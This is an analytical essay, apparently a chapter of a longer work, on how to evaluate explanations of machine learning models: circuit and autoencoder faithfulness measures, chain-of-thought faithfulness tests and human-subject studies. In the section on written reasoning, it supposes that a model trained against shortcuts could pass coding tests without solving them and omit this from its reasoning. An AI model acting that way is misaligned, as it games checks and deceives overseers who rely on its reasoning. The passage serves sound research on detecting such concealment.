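Different tests often favour different explanations. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) points out that some saliency methods had outperformed their rivals on other measures before failing the randomisation test. Chanin compared how different measures ranked the same autoencoders. The average rank correlation between measures was 0.44 for four very different autoencoders and 0.08, or close to no agreement, for four similar ones. Researchers usually compare similar designs, so the winner may depend mainly on the choice of measure.

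The same test can give different results depending on its settings. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) altered published circuits to make thousands of pairs, equal in size, and measured how often the faithfulness score ranked the circuit that did worse on new prompts above the other. In a task where GPT-2 has to complete a date with a later year, this happened in 4.4% of pairs when the test used replacement signals from other prompts, and in 53.4%, close to chance, when it used zeros. The circuits wrongly ranked higher were on average 25.5 percentage points worse.

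Geng and colleagues attribute the wrong rankings to the replacement signals, which give the circuit's remaining parts inputs they would never get in normal use. A circuit can score well because it handles those inputs. When the team restored some of the original signals in 100 selected cases, the ranking reversed in 96. The problem also affects circuits that researchers would find in practice. Among the outputs of four automatic search methods, the score ranked the worse circuit higher in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, even when the replacement signals came from other prompts.

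However, they used another test to decide what counted as "worse". They ran each circuit with replaced signals and counted how often it completed the date with a later year in the date task, or how often its answer matched the whole model's in the other tasks. The faithfulness score compared all the probabilities the model gave to possible answers. A circuit can do better on one test and worse on the other without either result being a mistake, but a gap of 25 points is hard to dismiss in this way.

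Sometimes two different explanations are equally good. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a simple copying task, varying how common the words in the prompts were. The circuits for rare and common words used different connections, but circuits found with one kind of word also worked on the others, which suggests that the models used a single mechanism. In all but the smallest model, the connections that most of the circuits shared recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. To check that their tests could detect separate mechanisms, the team trained small models to use two, and the tests distinguished them.

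They also found that many studies keep every outgoing connection from a circuit's parts when scoring it, including connections that the search had rejected. This shortcut inflated accuracy by as much as 85 percentage points.

Descriptive accuracy behaves like several quantities, although Murdoch and colleagues define it as if it were one. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* helps explain why. It treats an explanation as a simplified model that should answer a chosen set of questions about the network. The evaluator must choose the questions and how often each one comes up (μ), the permitted forms of explanation, and a measure of error (D). The explanation's inaccuracy is the average of D over questions drawn from μ.

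The surrogate rule list agreed with the lender's network on 92% of the test records, so it is 92% accurate for questions of the form "would the network refuse this applicant?" It can't be used to answer questions about how the network's estimate would change if someone switched off a neuron. The same definition of accuracy therefore gives a different number for each set of questions. A single score would require weighting the questions, and the weights depend on what somebody wants to know.

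This accounts for some of the conflicts, such as the one between the benchmark's two circuit scores. Others come from faulty measures, such as the one that ranked a perfect autoencoder below 11 imperfect ones, which no sensible choice of questions would justify. In cases like the 75 circuits, the evidence doesn't single out one explanation, and more examples of the same kind wouldn't help. The paper recommends asking harder questions through more targeted interventions when a network has several routes to the same answer, and narrowing the permitted forms of explanation when many of them fit.

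### Reasoning that a model writes down

Written reasoning from language models is now the hardest case. It looks like an accurate account of how the model reached its answer. It can also help produce that answer, because the model generates each word based on the ones before it. The accuracy of the account and its effect on the answer are separate properties, and each has its own test.

Researchers can test whether a model's written reasoning leaves out something that influenced its answer. They ask a question with and without a hint, such as "a professor thinks the answer is B". If the hint changes the answer to B, they check whether the reasoning mentions it. The omission rate is the share of changed answers whose reasoning doesn't mention the hint. Models sometimes change their answers at random, so researchers need to repeat each version several times before attributing a change to the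 hint. The rate also covers only the influences that researchers thought to test. The experiments summarised in *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* used hints of this kind.

The second test removes or alters a written step and checks whether the answer changes. This test produced the low scores of general-purpose models in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*. A low score suggests that the model could have answered without the written steps, though they might still correctly describe what happened inside the network. A high score doesn't rule out omissions, because an answer can depend on every written step and also on a hint that none of them mentions.

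Training could change the omission rate as well. Suppose developers penalize a model for taking shortcuts, such as writing code that passes the tests without solving the problem, and the penalty also applies to what the model writes in its reasoning. The model could avoid the penalty by giving up the shortcuts, or by taking them without mentioning them. Someone who read only the reasoning would see the same improvement in both cases.

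Training that changes a language model's behaviour can also change its account of that behaviour, so a test of its written reasoning can go out of date. A check on the attribution method for the lender's network should hold until the lender changes the network or the method, because nobody trains the network to produce a good Shapley value. Evaluators also need evidence from outside the written reasoning to count what it leaves out. For a programming task they can inspect the finished code, but many influences on an answer leave no such evidence.

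*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) includes a framework for examining how reliable existing measures of written reasoning are. It distinguishes contextual faithfulness (roughly, whether an answer depends on the written steps) from parametric faithfulness (roughly, whether the steps reflect what the model has stored in its weights).

### What a good score supports

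Suppose an auditor changes Dana's late payments from three to one and the network's estimate falls from 32% to 19%. This test is enough to establish that the change, with everything else in the file held fixed, lowers the estimate by 13 points. It doesn't confirm that late payments should be assigned exactly 10 points in the attribution, because that number depends on the conventions of the Shapley calculation. It also doesn't show whether the network treats other applicants the same way or which neurons were involved.

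Scores on larger tests have the same limits. A circuit with an f of 0.95 reproduces 95% of the model's preference for the right answer, on prompts like those tested and with one kind of replacement signal. If the score stays high with other replacement signals, and random circuits of the same size score near zero, a researcher has good grounds to say the circuit is sufficient for the task. To call it *the* mechanism, she would also have to show that no other circuit does equally well, and Makou and colleagues' results suggest that another often does.

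A high description score for a sparse autoencoder supports the claim that a reader could predict when its features are active. Showing that training produced those features requires a comparison with a random network, which takes little compute, and showing that the model uses them requires an intervention. For written reasoning, a low omission rate on planted hints is a reason to expect the model to mention similar hints, at least until its developers train it again.

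## Who judges whether an explanation is relevant, and by what test?

An auditor can test an attribution against the lender's network without speaking to Dana, but can't test its relevance that way because relevance depends on the audience.

Suppose the lender adds attributions to the screen its loan officers use. It could ask the officers whether they like the attributions, or hide the network's estimates and see whether the officers can predict them. It could compare how many bad loans the officers approve with and without the attributions. It could also wait for a real problem, such as complaints from new parents, and see whether the attributions help anyone find the cause and fix it. Experiments suggest that these tests often give different results, though researchers often run only one and assume the others would agree.

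### Working out what a model will do

People find simpler models easier to work through, which is the assumption behind measuring interpretability by counting rules or coefficients. In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) asked 1,000 people online to run a model by hand. Some got a decision tree or a logistic regression, and others got a neural network with three units between input and output. The researchers then asked participants what the model would return if one input changed slightly.

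Slack and colleagues counted the operations, such as comparisons and multiplications, that a computer needs for the same prediction. As the count rose, people took longer and made more mistakes, and they reached their limit with the largest networks. The count can differ between predictions from the same model. One decision tree needs 17 operations for one input and 32 for another, which fits Lipton's suggestion that a model's size is separate from the work needed for one prediction.

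The inputs had names like "a" and "b", so the experiment tested arithmetic and couldn't show whether meaningful features help. Slack and colleagues also cite earlier experiments with 900 people, in which more complicated rules slowed participants down but didn't significantly affect their accuracy. A model's length may therefore predict users' effort better than their mistakes.

### Clear models and large mistakes

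Being able to predict a model's output would matter more if it helped people use the model well. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested whether it does in four experiments with 3,800 people on Mechanical Turk (*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, 2018). They registered their hypotheses before each experiment so they couldn't fit them to the results.

Participants estimated the prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side with help from a linear model. Some had a model that used two features, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and others had one that used eight. Half of each group saw the model's weights, such as $350,000 per bathroom, and the other half saw only its predictions. The researchers chose the models and apartments so that both models gave the same rounded price in almost every case. Differences between the groups therefore came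 from how the model was presented.

In the first experiment, 1,250 people took part, about 250 of them without any model. For each of 12 apartments, participants with a model guessed what it would predict (uₘ), saw its actual prediction (m), and then gave their own estimate of the price (uₐ). The researchers calculated

simulation error = |m − uₘ| and deviation = |m − uₐ|.

A low simulation error means that the participant could predict the model's output, and a low deviation means that the participant followed it. Following the model made sense for the ten ordinary apartments because it was more accurate than the participants. The model overpriced the last two apartments, which had more bathrooms than bedrooms, so participants did better there by deviating from it.

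People who saw the weights of the two-feature model simulated it best, as expected. But on the ordinary apartments, they followed their model no more closely than people with the eight-feature black box followed theirs. The experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of $50,000, so it could have missed a smaller one.

Seeing the weights made people worse at catching a large mistake. The researchers invented an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model added $700,000 to its price for the second and third bathrooms. Participants who could see the weights stayed closer to this inflated price than those who couldn't. The effect was less consistent for a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms. On the ordinary apartments, people who saw all eight weights simulated the model least accurately, gave prices furthest from the model's and made the largest errors.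 Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had not planned this comparison.

The second experiment, with 750 people and prices cut to a tenth, gave nearly the same results. In the third, 1,000 people estimated every price before they saw a model and could then revise their estimates. This allowed the researchers to measure how far each person moved towards the model:

weight of advice = |u₂ − u₁| / |m − u₁|.

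Here u₁ is the first estimate and u₂ is the revised one, so someone who ignores the model scores 0 and someone who adopts its price scores 1. People with the small, clear model moved their estimates no further toward its price than people with the large black box did. This time, however, people who saw the model's weights corrected its mistakes as well as everyone else did.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the weights had distracted people from the odd layout of the apartments. The fourth experiment, with 800 people, left out the step of guessing the model's price, because participants in the first two experiments might also have anchored on their own guess. The weights still made people worse at correcting the model's mistakes, so anchoring on the guess can't be the whole explanation. Among participants who saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms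 and bathrooms, the difference disappeared. This fits the idea that the weights had distracted people, but the warning also asked them to take the layout into account, which may have led them to change their estimates whether or not they had already noticed the layout.

The participants were lay people using one kind of model for one kind of task. They also saw all eight features of each apartment, so a model that used only two may have seemed crude to them. The experiments are still strong evidence that people can predict a model's output well without using the model any better. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, who were looking for a flaw, used the weights to find that extra bathrooms would distort the model's predictions. Seeing the same weights hindered participants who were trying to price an apartment.

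### What people prefer

Asking people which explanation they prefer is easier than testing their decisions, but their preference can depend on the task they were doing when they saw it. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) showed people 24 photographs of meals and asked whether fat made up more than a given share of the nutrients. A simulated AI answered the question for each meal, and the researchers deliberately made six of its answers wrong. The explanation for an answer was either four photographs of similar meals or a list of the ingredients the AI had recognised.

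In one experiment, 183 people were told the true fat content and had to predict the AI's answer. This is a proxy task, a simplified stand-in for real use. In the other experiment, 102 people had to judge the fat content themselves, and 65 of them saw both the AI's answers and its explanations.

| | Similar meals | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred by people predicting the AI | 62% | 38% |
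| Preferred by people judging the meals | 37% | 63% |
| Correct judgements when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct judgements when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

People preferred one explanation in the proxy task and the other when judging the meals. The explanation they preferred when judging the meals also left them more likely to repeat the AI's mistakes. The proxy task did not reveal this difference, because people predicted the AI's decisions equally well (64%) with either explanation. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

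They think the difference comes from effort. Someone who has to predict the AI's answer must study its explanation, while someone judging a meal can skip the explanation and accept the answer. They then asked 11 people to judge meals while thinking aloud, and eight preferred the similar meals, as people in the proxy task had. Thinking aloud may have made them pay more attention than usual. The group was small, but the result suggests that think-aloud studies may misrepresent how people normally read explanations.

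Explanations helped overall. People judged 46% of the meals correctly on their own, 68% with the AI's answers, and 74% with both its answers and explanations. However, someone who copied every AI answer would have scored 75%.

### Data scientists and their tools

Lay people may be the wrong judges of tools made for experts. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) watched 11 data scientists examine a model that predicted income from US census data. Six used an additive model that shows each feature's effect as a curve, the kind Caruana and colleagues used for pneumonia. The other five used SHAP, a program that calculates Shapley values, to examine an ensemble of decision trees.

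The task contained six common problems, most of which the researchers had planted in the data. They had replaced the age of a tenth of the high earners with 38, the average, so predicted income jumped at 38. Four of the 11 participants found this suspicious. Another couldn't say why the jump was there but decided it made sense. Only one participant noticed that "Federal Employee", "Federal Worker" and "Federal Govt." were the same category. On average, the participants found 2.5 of the six problems, yet they rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

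Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists and gave about half of them charts with the labels rearranged so that the least important features seemed the most important. Compared with people who saw the real charts, this group had less confidence in the model, but they rated the explanations as no less reasonable and the model as no less ready for use. For each type of chart, fewer than 6% of participants could accurately describe what the scores meant.

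People read the additive model's charts more accurately than SHAP's. Caruana, who helped develop such models, co-wrote the paper, but the team had registered this comparison in advance. Participants who had used machine learning for longer tended to be less willing to deploy the model.

Some participants trusted the tools because they were popular, and this seems to be common. In the survey of 34 researchers and practitioners in *Position*, 47.1% said popularity was a main reason for choosing a method, and 29.4% cited rigorous research. About three-quarters said explanations had helped their project at least moderately. Given Kaur and colleagues' results, this is weak evidence that the explanations worked, because people can be confident in charts they have misread.

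### Trials with doctors

The data scientists knew about models but had no special knowledge of the people in the census. A doctor is an expert on her patients rather than on models. To measure what an explanation adds for her, researchers need a trial that separates its effect from the effect of the prediction it comes with.

Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues did this with ten clinicians, nine of them sonographers, in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (2025). The clinicians estimated the age of a foetus from ultrasound images, first unaided, then with a model's estimate, and finally with an explanation too. The explanation showed parts of training images that resembled the new one, much as Rudin's bird classifier does.

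The model's estimate cut the clinicians' average error from 23.5 days to 15.7, and adding the explanation cut it further to 14.3. The estimate's effect was very large, with a Cohen's d (the difference divided by the typical spread between people) of 1.47. The explanation's additional effect was small (d = 0.26) and could easily be due to chance (p = 0.6).

Ten people are too few to rule out a modest benefit. The statistical test also treated the stages as if different people had taken part in each, which makes a consistent improvement harder to detect. But the explanations always came last, so practice may account for some of the gain. The model's average error was 9.4 days, and the clinicians would have been more accurate if they had copied its estimates. Although they were experts in ultrasound, nobody had trained them to judge age by eye.

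Clinicians responded very differently to the explanations, and some did worse with them than without. Neither experience nor anything else Nicolson and colleagues knew about the clinicians beforehand predicted who would benefit. Unlike in the experiment on fat content, those who later rated the explanations as more helpful had generally seen their error fall more (the correlation between rating and change in error was −0.74). But Nicolson and colleagues also cite a study of prescribing decisions that found no such correlation. Explanations slightly raised the clinicians' confidence in their own estimates but not their trust in the model.

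Reviews of the medical literature differ on how often explanations help. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* covers 13 studies that measured performance. Explanations improved it in five, made no difference in six and worsened it in two. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reports better diagnosis in 23 of 34 studies, but some of those gains may come from the AI's predictions rather than its explanations. In one study the review counts as positive, accuracy rose from 82.5% to 88.5% with an AI system that included explanations, but that result doesn't show how much the explanations contributed. Both reviews' counts also give small studies as much weight as large ones.

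The broadest evidence comes from Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), who in *AutoAnalysis* had AI agents find and combine the results of 420 papers on people working with generative AI, in medicine and many other fields. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 on Hedges' g, a version of Cohen's d corrected for small samples. Where researchers had also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse, by 0.35, than the better of the people alone or the AI alone.

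The gain over people working alone was larger when the AI gave explanations (p = 0.002). This doesn't show that the explanations caused the larger gain, because the experiments with explanations may have differed from the others in many ways. Vaccaro and colleagues looked at many such factors without correcting for the number of comparisons, and they call the analysis exploratory. Nicolson and colleagues' study is better suited to testing what explanations add, but it is far smaller than Vaccaro and colleagues' collection. Neither gives a reliable estimate of how much an explanation helps an expert.

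### Crowd workers and experts

Results from crowd workers may not carry over to experts. Vaccaro and colleagues found that crowd workers gained less from AI than other participants did. A chest X-ray study summarised by Nicolson and colleagues found that explanations could help people who weren't experts in the task, but the experts didn't improve significantly. The first finding is about having AI help at all and the second is about adding explanations to it, so they don't conflict.

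Genc, Ahsen and Zhang (2025), in *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension*, asked 4,302 lay people on Mechanical Turk to classify radiology reports as normal or abnormal, and also found that explanations improved performance. This result could help a hospital decide whether to show explanations to patients, but it is less relevant to radiologists, who already know how to read the reports.

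*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) offers a reason for such differences. It treats an explanation as information for a decision and judges it by how much it adds to what the person already knows. In two earlier experiments that the paper re-examines, explanations reliably helped people spot deceptive text but hardly helped them judge whether a text was positive or negative. In the latter case, the explanations contained little that readers couldn't see for themselves. The paper recommends first testing people without explanations, then choosing explanations that supply what they lack.

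The lender could do the same. If its officers already refuse almost everyone with three late payments, an attribution to late payments will rarely change a decision, however accurate it is. An attribution that reveals the false pattern about incomes just under £31,000 would give them a reason to overrule the network.

### Different readers of one model

In Murdoch and colleagues' example, a patient, a doctor and a biologist need different but consistent explanations of the same genetic model. Suppose the model has learned that variants of two genes, A and B, thicken the heart muscle only when a person has both. The biologist wants to know whether the model learns the same interaction when it is retrained, so that she can decide whether to test it in the laboratory. The doctor wants to know which of her patients have both variants. A patient who has only the variant of gene A may just want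 to know whether to worry.

The patient and the biologist can each judge only whether their own explanation helps them. The patient might find it useful to hear that variant A is dangerous, because this would persuade her to have regular check-ups, but it would contradict the biologist's explanation. Someone who knows the model has to check whether the two explanations are consistent by comparing what they imply about the same person. If that person has only variant A, the patient's explanation implies a raised risk and the biologist's doesn't, and the model's prediction shows which explanation is wrong.

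Accounts can also conflict because readers use words differently. Sanchez and Yu point out that "bias" means a systematic error of estimation to a statistician but suggests discrimination to a regulator. Both could agree with a report that the lender's network is "unbiased" yet believe different things about the network.

Experts can also be misled by plausible explanations, so Sanchez and Yu recommend blinded reviews with negative controls, which are results that the method did not report as findings. In the study of heart muscle mass, biologists reviewed the suggested genes and combinations alongside random combinations and ones the method had ranked in the middle, without knowing which were controls. If they had rated the random combinations as highly as the suggested ones, their approval would have meant very little.

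### Judging interpretability by what it lets people do

*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) proposes testing whether interpretability research is actionable, meaning that its findings lead people to make decisions they wouldn't otherwise have made, for a purpose outside interpretability itself. The purpose might be to make a model more accurate or safer, or to help users know better when to trust it. *Position* similarly argues that explanations are valuable only if the people who receive them can understand and act on them. But it mainly criticizes methods that promise to help those people, not research on a model's internals that aims at scientific understanding.

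Orgad and colleagues describe actionability along two dimensions, concreteness and validation. Concreteness is how precisely the research specifies an action. "This neuron may matter for fairness" is vague, but an engineer at the lender could carry out the instruction "hold this neuron at zero when the applicant has taken parental leave." Validation is the strength of the evidence that the action works. The lender would need to show that the change stopped unfair refusals of new parents without making the model's other estimates worse.

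In one example from Orgad and colleagues, researchers estimated how each training demonstration affected a robot's performance and removed the harmful ones. The robot then outperformed earlier systems while using only a third of the data. In another, a team found chess strategies in the program AlphaZero and taught them to grandmasters. Both teams named an action and tested it. Orgad and colleagues admit that such cases are a small part of the literature. Even at a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, reviewers flagged 21.8% of the submissions as not actionable enough.

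The standard also requires comparing interpretability methods with methods that involve no interpretation. Engineers often want to steer a language model, or push its output in a chosen direction, for example towards refusing dangerous requests. Interpretability researchers do this by changing the model's internal activity. According to Orgad and colleagues, a 2025 benchmark called AxBench showed that prompting (telling the model in words what to do) and fine-tuning (training it a little further) often worked better. An engineer whose only aim is to steer the model would have little reason to look inside it.

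That result counts against using these methods for steering, but it doesn't show that their descriptions of the model are false. A correct description may not provide the quickest way to change a model's behavior. An explanation can also be useful without being accurate, like Jacovi and Goldberg's hypothetical highlights, which helped users while misrepresenting the model. Orgad and colleagues therefore keep faithfulness among their criteria and test whether changing the components an explanation names has the predicted effect.

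Their definition fits some kinds of work badly. An auditor who examines the lender's network, finds nothing wrong and approves it as planned has made the same decision she would have made without the audit. The audit may still have been worth doing, because she now has better grounds for approving the network.

A more common objection is that nobody can know in advance which discoveries will be useful. The computer scientist David Bau defends curiosity-driven research for this reason. Orgad and colleagues agree that such work is necessary, and one of their examples supports him. In 2021, researchers proposed that certain layers of a language model act like a memory, without recommending a use for the idea. Others later built on it to edit individual facts in a model. A strict demand for immediate results might have discouraged the first paper. But the example is a limited defence, because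 Orgad and colleagues could identify it only after the idea had succeeded. They ask researchers to name a goal and an audience even when the application is still far off, which takes a curious researcher little effort.

### A language model as judge or reader

Researchers often test explanations on a language model instead of a person, as Tigges and colleagues did with descriptions of neurons. Such tests are weak evidence of whether people will notice and use the information in an explanation.

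Many of the failures described above came from limited attention and effort, which may not affect a language model in the same way. Given a calculator, it could compute an apartment's price as exactly with the eight-feature model as with the two-feature one, so both models would probably be easy for it to simulate. People found the two-feature model with visible weights the easiest to simulate and the eight-feature one the hardest. A language model would also process the whole explanation of a meal's fat content, which a person in a hurry might skip. Relying on a single judge could also hide the differences that Nicolson and colleagues found among ten clinicians looking at the same kind of explanation.

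Some researchers have compared language models with people on simpler judgements. The language model that classified papers for *Position* mostly agreed with the researchers' own answers. In *AutoAnalysis*, a model from a different company rechecked the other agents' decisions and agreed with 90% of those about abstracts and 83% of those about full papers. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that models from different families can make the same errors, so agreement between models doesn't establish accuracy. Both tasks also concerned facts written in the papers. No document records whether an explanation gave a doctor insight, so a language model asked to judge that would have to guess how the doctor would react.

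A better test would be to give doctors and a language model the same explanations and the same decisions to make, then check whether both did best with the same explanations. If they did, researchers could use the model to discard weak explanations before a trial. Sanchez and Yu would let specialised AI systems take part in expert review, but only if someone has first tested the systems for safety and trustworthiness.

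The problem is different when a language model is the intended reader. If the lender has an AI agent look for faults in its network, the number of faults the agent finds is direct evidence of whether the explanations are relevant to the agent. In *Agentic-imodels*, scores from language-model readers predicted how well AI agents did on later tasks, which is useful evidence for that audience. The engineer who has to approve the agent's repairs may need a shorter explanation, which the lender would have to test with engineers.

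## Do the three criteria need separate scores?

Suppose the lender's officers rely on an explanation that attributes the network's predictions to late payments, and approve bad loans. The network may have learned a pattern that doesn't hold among borrowers, in which case the lender needs better data or a different model. The network may be sound but the attribution method inaccurate, and then retraining the network would waste money. Or both may be right and the officers misread the chart. A single score for the explanation could fall by the same amount in all three cases, so the lender wouldn't know which problem to fix.

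A combined score can also hide a low score on one criterion behind a high score on another. *Position* gives the example of a saliency map that correctly highlights a lesion on a mammogram. If the radiologist has already found the lesion, and the map shows nothing about risk or what to do next, it is faithful but of little use to her. A more faithful map would get a higher average score but be no more useful.

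### Two surrogates with the same scores

Suppose a model sorts 1,000 loans into "repay" and "default" and gets 910 right. A surrogate rule list agrees with the model on 880. The model's predictive accuracy, P, is 0.91, and the surrogate's descriptive accuracy, D, is 0.88 if agreement is the measure. These two figures don't determine how many loans the surrogate classifies correctly.

The surrogate is right when it agrees with a correct model. It is also right when it disagrees with a mistaken one, because there are only two possible answers. Let w be the share of all loans on which the model is wrong and the surrogate disagrees. The surrogate disagrees with the model on 1 − D of the loans altogether, so it disagrees on 1 − D − w while the model is right. The surrogate's own accuracy is therefore

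[P − (1 − D − w)] + w = P + D − 1 + 2w.

In this example, that comes to 0.79 + 2w. The value of w is at least 0 and at most 0.09, because the model is wrong on only 90 loans, so the surrogate's accuracy could be anywhere from 79% to 97%. The table shows the two extremes.

| Number of loans | Surrogate A (w = 0) | Surrogate B (w = 0.09) |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate agrees with the model | 880 | 880 |
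| Surrogate is right about the borrower | 790 | 970 |
| Model's mistakes that the surrogate repeats | 90 | 0 |
| Mistakes that only the surrogate makes | 120 | 30 |

Someone forecasting defaults should prefer B, and should probably use it instead of the model. But B would mislead an auditor, because it is right in every case the model gets wrong. If all 90 of the model's mistakes were predictions that new parents would default, B would hide the problem completely. A repeats all 90 mistakes, but it also makes 120 that the model never made, and the auditor would have to separate the two.

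If the surrogate disagreed with the network at random, w would be about 0.011 (0.09 × 0.12) and the surrogate's accuracy would be about 81%. But a short rule list can't reproduce all of a network's odd exceptions, so it may instead disagree most often where the network has learned a quirk, which is where an auditor most needs an accurate description.

The average of P and D is 89.5% for both surrogates. The surrogate's own accuracy is higher for B, the one that misleads the auditor. She would learn more from measuring agreement on the model's mistakes alone, which is 100% for A and 0% for B. None of these figures shows whether anyone could use either list, since they would be the same for a list of four rules or 400.

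The formula works only with two classes. With three or more, a surrogate can disagree with the model's wrong answer and still be wrong, so P, D and w no longer determine the surrogate's accuracy.

### What researchers measure

Published research rarely covers all three criteria. *Position* surveyed 617 conference papers and found that 56% claimed to test faithfulness, but only 11% claimed to include a user study. So at most 11% claimed both, and at least about a third claimed neither.

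The researchers selected papers by keywords in their abstracts, and a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, decided which were mainly about explainability. It then answered 20 yes-or-no questions about what each paper claimed, without judging the quality of the experiments. None of the questions concerned the accuracy of the model being explained, so the survey doesn't show how often researchers check it.

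The researchers checked only 25 answers by hand, too few to establish the error rate for any one question. The language model disagreed with them on 12% of those answers. If it wrongly answered "yes" about user studies at that rate, it would report them in 12% of papers even if none had one. The error rate for user studies is probably lower, since a paper that includes one usually makes that clear. The survey also left out conferences on human-computer interaction, where user studies are more common. In a smaller check of papers from two 2025 conferences, one on computer vision and one on language, about a fifth claimed to include a user study.

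Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, arrived at a much lower figure. They searched the Scopus database and found 18,254 papers with terms such as "explainable AI" in the title or abstract. Only 253 also contained a phrase suggesting that people had taken part in an evaluation. The team read those 253 and found that 128, or 0.7% of the original 18,254, had tested an explanation method with people. Of the rest, 109 had not and 16 were off topic.

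That figure is better read as a minimum. The search counted a paper only if its title or abstract contained a word such as "human" or "user" followed by one such as "evaluation", "feedback" or "interview". The list left out "study", so the search would have missed an abstract that mentioned only a "user study". It would also have missed studies described only in the body of a paper. Suh and colleagues acknowledge that the search was imprecise, but note that even a tenfold error would leave the share at 7%. They also cite an earlier review of 300 papers from leading conferences, in which one in five evaluated explanations with users and one in three relied only on anecdotes.

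The estimates therefore range from under 1% to about 20%, depending on which papers researchers count and how they look for user studies. The human evaluations in the papers that Suh and colleagues read by hand could also be weak. Thirteen of the 128 didn't report how many people took part. Many asked participants little more than whether they found the method explainable, or compared it with an obviously worse explanation. Some of the papers without a human evaluation claimed that their method was explainable by design and so didn't need one.

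Practitioners often compare explanations with expert knowledge, a check that mixes the criteria. Of the 34 surveyed for *Position*, 44.1% had done this, 35.3% had used a quantitative measure and 11.8% had run a user study (they could give more than one answer). If an expert rejects an explanation, the fault could lie in the model, the explanation method or the expert's own beliefs. Even if she accepts it, the explanation may cite a reason the model never used. This comparison is a good way to notice a problem, but further tests are needed to find its cause.

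*Position* recommends checking whether an automated score predicts how well people do a specific task before using the score as a substitute for testing them. For example, the lender could measure the connection between descriptive accuracy and human relevance by testing whether officers catch more bad refusals when they use an attribution method that scores higher on faithfulness.

### Whether the criteria rise and fall together

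One score would be enough if the criteria always rose and fell together. Liu and Udell (2020), in *Impact of Accuracy on Model Interpretations*, tried to measure how predictive accuracy affects descriptive accuracy. They took 25 datasets, including one about credit applications, and trained models on smaller and smaller shares of each, which made the models less accurate. At each size, they refitted the models on many random resamples and ranked the features by importance, using eight combinations of model and interpretation method.

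Liu and Udell scored the rankings by the share of resamples in which the top three features came out in their most common order, and by how closely the rankings agreed on average. For example, the orders ABC and BAC disagree about one of three pairs of features, so the distance between them is 1/3 before the extra weight given to the top ranks. Both scores rose as the models became more accurate. For rankings of features across a whole dataset, the coefficients of a logistic regression did best when accuracy was high, and SHAP applied to an ensemble of decision trees did best when accuracy was low.

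However, both scores measure stability. They compare rankings from different fitted models but don't compare any ranking with the model it describes, so a method that ignored the model and listed the features alphabetically would get a perfect score. The coefficients of a logistic regression describe the fitted model exactly, even if it was trained on 50 cases and predicts badly, but they get a low score when refitting produces a different model each time.

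Liu and Udell present their first score as an upper bound on how often a method finds the true ranking, r*:

P(r = r*) ≤ P(r = most common ranking).

The bound holds because no ranking can appear more often than the most common one. A low score therefore means that the correct ranking can't appear often, but a high score is possible even when every ranking is wrong. The experiment also varied accuracy by changing the amount of training data, so it can't separate the effect of accuracy from the effect of having more or less data.

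The criteria influence one another in other ways. An explanation can reveal an error that the developers then correct, and a limit of seven rules can make a model easier to describe but worse at predicting. A lender that cuts its rule list from 40 rules to seven therefore needs to measure both how much predictive accuracy it lost and whether its officers understand the list better.

### Explanations that have to simplify

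Another objection is that explanations may need to be partly false to be useful. Nobody can understand a network with 5,000 parameters by considering all of them, and a surrogate with seven rules describes a procedure the network doesn't follow. If such inaccuracies help people understand the network, a score that penalised every departure from it would favour explanations nobody could understand.

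Scientists often use deliberate distortions, called idealisations. The ideal gas law treats the particles of a gas as if they never interacted, but still explains how pressure, volume and temperature are related. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, contrasts this law with a 2021 Dutch model of nitrogen pollution. To reduce computation, the modellers assumed that nitrogen from roads spread only 5 kilometres, but let nitrogen from farms travel much further. The model therefore attributed too much of the pollution to farms, and the modellers later dropped the assumption.

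Sullivan takes her account of the difference from the philosopher Michael Strevens, who holds that an idealisation succeeds if it distorts only what makes no difference to the result. The ideal gas law ignores interactions between particles, which barely affect a gas at low pressure and high temperature. At high pressure they matter, and physicists need a different law. In the pollution case, responsibility depended heavily on how far the nitrogen from roads spread.

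According to Sullivan, the philosopher Will Fleisher uses this idea to defend methods such as LIME, because they simplify a black box and pick out the features that made a difference to its decision. Sullivan replies that a method can aim at a successful idealisation without achieving one, and she proposes tests. In her notation, b is the black box and e is the explanation's simpler model. The strictest test of agreement requires b(x) = e(x) for every input x. Another test, called elimination, requires that

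b(X − Y) = b(X),

where X is all the input features and Y is any set of features that the explanation treats as irrelevant. Removing them should leave the black box's decision unchanged. A looser version of either test requires only that the condition hold with a probability above some threshold.

Surrogates A and B each disagree with the network on 12% of loans, so they fail the strict test of agreement but pass the looser one if the threshold is 80%. They could still fail elimination. Suppose a surrogate refuses Dana a loan because of her late payments and ignores her income. That simplification is harmless in her case if the network would refuse her at any income, but if the network would approve her at £35,000, the surrogate has omitted something that mattered.

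Sullivan concludes that LIME and SHAP risk failing as idealisations. In one comparison she cites, even the best method agreed with the black box only about 85% of the time. Other researchers had made LIME and SHAP hide the feature that mattered most. She knew of no experiment that captured elimination.

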